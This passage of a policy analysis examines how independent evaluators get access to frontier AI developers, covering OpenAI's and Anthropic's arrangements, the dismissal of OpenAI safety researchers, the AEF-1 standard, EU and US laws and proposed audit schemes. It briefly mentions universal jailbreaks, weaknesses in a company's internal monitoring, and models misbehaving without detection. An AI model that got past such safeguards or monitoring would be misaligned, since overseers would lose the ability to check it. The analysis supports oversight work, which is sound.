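Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees are useful because they point out what evaluators are missing. Her objection is strong because evaluators can request a record only if they know or suspect it exists.

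OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive internal tools and models that matter most for checking the company's safety claims.

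Both descriptions can be true. Few employees at a large company can see everything, and METR's access to a whole training run may be more useful than a year of Slack messages. Access to Slack would also expose personal matters and product plans unrelated to safety. But Altman promised access like an employee's, and employees don't need to notify the company before talking to a colleague. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which they probably do, but they don't fulfill the September pledge.

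### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic has gone further, at least with METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that in October the company gave six METR evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and that they can publish their conclusions about its safety without a company veto. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, and is in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

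METR can't necessarily publish everything it sees, even though Anthropic can't veto its reports. Anthropic says it can't make some information public, such as details of computing and training, because it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see this material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. So the two could still disagree about what counts as sensitive.

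METR published reviews of Anthropic's August risk report on October 20 and November 5. The second review covered AI's role in speeding up Anthropic's research, and NPR reported that it had worried people in the field and led some to call for new regulation. The second review shows that METR can publish uncomfortable conclusions about Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about the new arrangement, because METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, before it had employee-like access. A stronger test will come when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic considers both damaging and confidential.

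Payment is the weak point in Anthropic's arrangements. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no stake in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially, but it is paying Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client. Still, each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of evaluation, and a firm investing that much will want the relationship to last.

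### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Companies need to control confidential information, and working on safety doesn't exempt anyone from the rules.

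The researchers dispute this and believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), gives the other two accounts. Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible, and reported it within minutes. Balesni was told that the company had lost trust because of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The three commentators help AI whistleblowers and openly criticize OpenAI, but they also report its explanation.

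Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without seeing the messages and the procedures. The three cases may have different explanations, since Wang's involves an email and the other two involve contact with evaluators. OpenAI could settle some of the dispute by publishing the rule it thinks Korbak and Balesni broke, which would reveal nothing confidential about its models.

For other employees, the uncertainty may matter more than who was right. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI knows something that an evaluator would want to hear but isn't sure whether the procedures allow sharing it. Staying silent is safe for the engineer, while sharing something the procedures prohibit might lead to dismissal, whatever protection whistleblower law offers. The dismissed researchers wrote that they feared the company's handling of the affair had already discouraged disagreement about safety. They have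 an interest in that view, but it is plausible.

The November agreements could help or hurt here. An employee on Apollo's approved list has clear permission to talk, which Korbak apparently thought the job already provided. But Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm what employees say before publishing it, unless Apollo can establish the fact independently. If only five people on the list could have known something, a request for confirmation would narrow the source to those five. OpenAI could fix this by promising in writing not to penalize anyone for answering an evaluator's questions honestly, even if the answer revealed more than the company wanted to share.

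In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) slightly overstated AI labs' control in concluding that they alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI did, and, according to Koch, outside investigators found at least one other incident that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks. OpenAI's work with METR survived the dismissals, and on October 22 METR published a report on weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. But victims can report only the attacks they notice. When a model misbehaves without leaving OpenAI's own computers, the public depends on an employee or an embedded evaluator who has seen it and is free to describe it.

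## Standards, laws and proposals for independent AI evaluation

OpenAI negotiated terms separately with each of its evaluators, so an evaluator that held out for better terms could lose the work to a less demanding rival. A shared standard would make it harder to pass over demanding evaluators, and evaluators have written one. Some governments have passed laws, though several are not yet in effect. Policy researchers have also proposed changing who hires and pays evaluators.

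### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND and SecureBio among the other founding members and notes that the European AI Office endorsed the standard's main provisions. AEF-1 is voluntary and covers one evaluation at a time. It comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results.

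*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions on evaluators' access and autonomy. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, so a developer that allowed only a fixed list of questions would fail this condition. Ideally, they can also examine the model's internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

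To ensure independence, the standard bars the developer from having organizational or financial control over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. It also covers transparency about methods.

Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator who already has enough access to do the work. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that people who designed tests but relied on others for computing, funding or models never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to keep testing without a provider's approval. But the problem is real, as a joint government exercise in 2025 illustrates. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and Britain led the testing, and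 no record shows Kenya running the models. Because AEF-1 is a checklist for a single evaluation, it can't show whether the evaluator could repeat the work the next year.

### Telling a company about a flaw

AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, treats security vulnerabilities differently from flaws in behavior.

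A security vulnerability is a reproducible weakness that attackers could soon use to do real harm and that the developer can fix. One example is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects. Transluce usually tells the developer first and waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is honestly trying to fix the problem.

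Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about behavioral flaws, such as deceiving or flattering users, because many of these flaws have no quick fix and knowing about them may help people choose a safer product.

Suppose Transluce finds that a public chatbot can be jailbroken and that it encourages users' delusions, and tells the developer about the jailbreak on March 1. Transluce would normally publish the jailbreak by April 30, but it could publish its report on the delusions as soon as it was ready. This is sensible, since criminals can exploit a jailbreak but gain little from learning about the other flaw.

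The 60-day limit in Transluce's policy covers only publicly available systems. A binding agreement with a developer can override the policy, so the ban on publishing about OpenAI's internal models takes precedence. The policy does give developers a reason not to retaliate against evaluators, because Transluce may skip the advance warning for a company that has done so repeatedly.

### What the open letter added

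The Forum published its open letter on September 18, 2026, six days after Altman and Amodei had promised evaluators deep access. The letter goes further than a checklist for a single test by calling on every leading AI company to embed evaluators from several organizations with different expertise. It also says evaluators should be able to tell the public how they disagree with each other or with employees.

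The letter also asks that evaluators be able to go straight to the company's board and have the same access as the senior employees who assess the same risks, including private conversations with staff. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, by contrast, OpenAI approves the list of employees to interview. To protect evaluators from retaliation, the AI Evaluator Forum wants their funding to continue after an unflattering report and lawsuits against them to be limited.

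Companies could still redact material, but only through a time-limited process and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The intellectual property exception is the weak point, since a company could claim that almost any detail of how it trains a model is a trade secret. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* sets a stricter rule for that research group's own work, allowing it to withhold a finding to prevent a clear safety harm but not to spare a company competitive harm. The group also caps income from for-profit developers at 10 percent of its revenue and has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. Turning down such contracts would be harder for an evaluator that depended on them.

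### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's standard labels some evaluators independent when they aren't. The checklist includes a question about whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals commonly ask about recent interests as well as current ones, and PNAS, a leading journal, asks about the previous 48 months.

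Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been discussing a job with the company, yet the answer to the employment question was "No". Another evaluator had left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but that history was missing from the report's checklist.

The objection to the employment question is right, and the question would be easy to fix. But the standard's general clause on conflicts of interest seems to cover job offers, so the standard may not let people hide one. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's own assessment for the Anthropic job talks, so METR apparently told its readers about them. Disclosure may not be enough, though, when an evaluator hopes to work for the company. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for their treatment guidelines. A panelist with ties to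 a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop an AI company's competitor from controlling its evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose the competitor's shares. A competitor with influence might make the evaluation too harsh. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works with OpenAI, though Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

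Future access is harder to protect, because a checklist about one evaluation doesn't require the company to invite the evaluator back. The secure funding the letter calls for would help an evaluator stay in operation, but an evaluator without access would still have no model to test. A contract guaranteeing several years of access would help more.

The last objection concerns donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if a charity with ties to BP and Shell paid for those companies' inspectors.

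Adan and colleagues take a more favorable view of grants. They count grants as under the evaluator's control because a donor can't withdraw them at will during the funded period. But a donor can decline to renew a grant, so an evaluator might still avoid upsetting the donor. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. That is a good argument for disclosing donors' stakes, which would take evaluators little effort, but it isn't evidence that any particular finding was wrong.

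Bak-Coleman reports only one reply. After the first essay, people involved in the project recommended reading AEF-1. The detailed objections appeared on December 3, 2026, so the Forum has had little time to answer them.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk. A code of practice sets out one way to comply, but signing it is voluntary.

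According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories to the code must give regulators a report on each model that covers external evaluations. They must also protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents quickly, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected. The code calls for independent external evaluation in addition to the developer's own tests. But it excuses developers from this if their model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

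The effect of these rules therefore depends heavily on who counts as qualified and independent. The AI Office, which enforces them, presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organizations in July 2026. Evaluators would need expertise in the risk they were testing for and would have to be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, presents this as the office's current view, which may change. Strict scoring would exclude evaluators with conflicts of interest, but if very few passed, more developers could say they had found nobody suitable.

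The AI Office's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. The Commission can also evaluate models itself. Under a draft rule that the Future of Life Institute (2026) reported in April, its access would include model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), the computers that run the model, and every level of access that employees have. This access would be much stronger than anything in OpenAI's contracts because the developer couldn't withdraw it after a bad result. But it would belong to the regulator, which might not publish its findings.

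### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company can comply without hiring outside evaluators, but it must disclose that it used none.

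SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company can't punish them for reporting a substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. That list doesn't include outside evaluators, so a safety researcher who took the same concern to METR couldn't rely on this section, although other laws might help. The section also doesn't protect embedded evaluators, because they aren't employees.

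New York's RAISE Act requires similar disclosures and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident. The act adds no whistleblower protections to those in the state's general labor law.

Illinois went further and required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law firm McDermott's summary, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, calls the audit requirement the first of its kind.

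Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can restrict copying and note-taking or make the auditor read documents on its premises.

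The company has to publish the report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. Because the deadline runs from receipt, the company can't delay publication by refusing to accept the report, as a British department can. The company could still ask for changes to earlier drafts. It also makes the redactions, and has to describe and justify them as far as it safely can. The attorney general also gets the redacted version, so it is hard for anyone outside the company to check whether a redaction was proper.

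A compliance audit is also different from a test of whether a model is dangerous. A company's framework might class a model as dangerous only if it can guide a beginner through every step of making a weapon. A model that helps with nine of ten steps would not meet that threshold, and the auditor could truthfully report that the company had complied. The audit would still be useful for catching a company that skipped a test it had promised to run.

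Fines are $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can bring a case. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of breaking the law may deter the company more than the fine.

A federal law could override all these state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. Congress hadn't passed anything similar to the Illinois act when Pritzker signed it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). A month before the signing, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* doubted the prospects of a leading federal proposal, the Obernolte-Trahan AI Act. Illinois will let companies follow a federal law instead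 of its own only if that law requires substantially equivalent audits and incident reports.

### Levels of assurance

A company can say that outsiders audited its model whether they spent a week questioning it or a year reading internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

The first level matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all advanced AI. At the second, which is the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole company. At the fourth and highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues don't think the third and fourth levels are feasible yet.

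A pilot in August 2026 showed one part of what higher levels might need. An evaluator normally has to send its test questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could read them and prepare its next model for them. Running the model itself would let the evaluator avoid this, but developers almost never hand over the weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the audit group AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google couldn't see, using hardware checks that kept each side's material hidden from the other. The method still relied on trusting Google at some points, so it is a step toward the highest level but doesn't reach it.

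The levels would make findings harder to reframe, because a company can't fairly present a level-one audit as proof that the whole organization is safe. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, so that a company can't keep quoting a good result after retraining the model. They would let companies correct factual errors, and would give boards the full report, while the public might see a redacted one.

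The paper proposes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Many of its contributors work for groups that could earn money from audits, including AVERI. This is a reason for caution about their case for more auditing, but less of a reason to reject the levels, which would also expose shallow work by auditors.

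### A clearinghouse to choose the auditor

In the Federation of American Scientists memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh address the auditor's dependence on its client more directly. They complain that AI safety claims still rely "entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies choose. "Entirely" is a little too strong, given the British institute's work, but companies do choose most of their outside evaluators.

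Under the proposal, companies that opted in would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign one to each audit, and pay them from the fees. Because the clearinghouse would choose the auditor, a company couldn't reward a particular auditor with the next contract.

Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year and there are five accredited auditors. If the company chooses its auditor, one who writes a gentle report might have a 90 percent chance of getting next year's job, compared with 50 percent for one who writes a harsh report. A harsh report would then cost the auditor $800,000 in expected income. If the clearinghouse assigns audits by lottery, each auditor has a 20 percent chance of getting next year's job whatever it wrote, so a harsh report costs it nothing as long as the company stays in the scheme.

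Membership is voluntary, though, so the company might leave. If a harsh report made leaving 40 percentage points more likely, the five auditors together would lose $800,000 in expected income, or $160,000 each. The auditor that wrote the report would have a fifth as much to lose as before, but the other four would now have a reason to resent harsh reports too. A company that expected a bad audit could also refuse to join. A public list of members would show that it was missing, but the company could say it stayed out because of the fee.

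If the auditor reported only to the company, the company could withhold the findings as easily as if it had picked the auditor itself. It could not withhold them if the auditor sent the report to the clearinghouse at the same time and the clearinghouse published it after a fixed period for redactions. The company would still decide what to do about the findings.

The clearinghouse would also need protection from the government. Garcia and Singh cite the Supreme Court's recent limits on independent agencies as a reason for private auditors to do the testing under federal oversight. But a president who can fire the clearinghouse's head could influence which auditors it accredits and where it sends them. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation,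 and the government would approve its standards. That would put some distance between the president and individual audits, although the government would still have influence through the standards.

### How the rules compare

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if companies give its findings little weight in their decisions. The laws address this slightly more than the voluntary standards do. The European act requires developers to reduce serious risks as well as measure them, and the state laws require companies to explain how they use risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. None of the American rules described here requires a company to act on an outside evaluator's finding.

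In the table, "yes" means a measure directly addresses that way of losing a finding, and "partly" means it helps but leaves a large gap.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | No test | Withheld | Delayed | Reframed | Discounted | Shelved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Act binding, code voluntary | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | California's in force, New York's due in January 2027 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
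| Illinois act | Signed, audits start in 2028 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Forum's open letter | Voluntary request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Assurance levels | Proposal | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Clearinghouse | Proposal | Partly | Only if it can publish | Only if it can publish | No | Partly | No |
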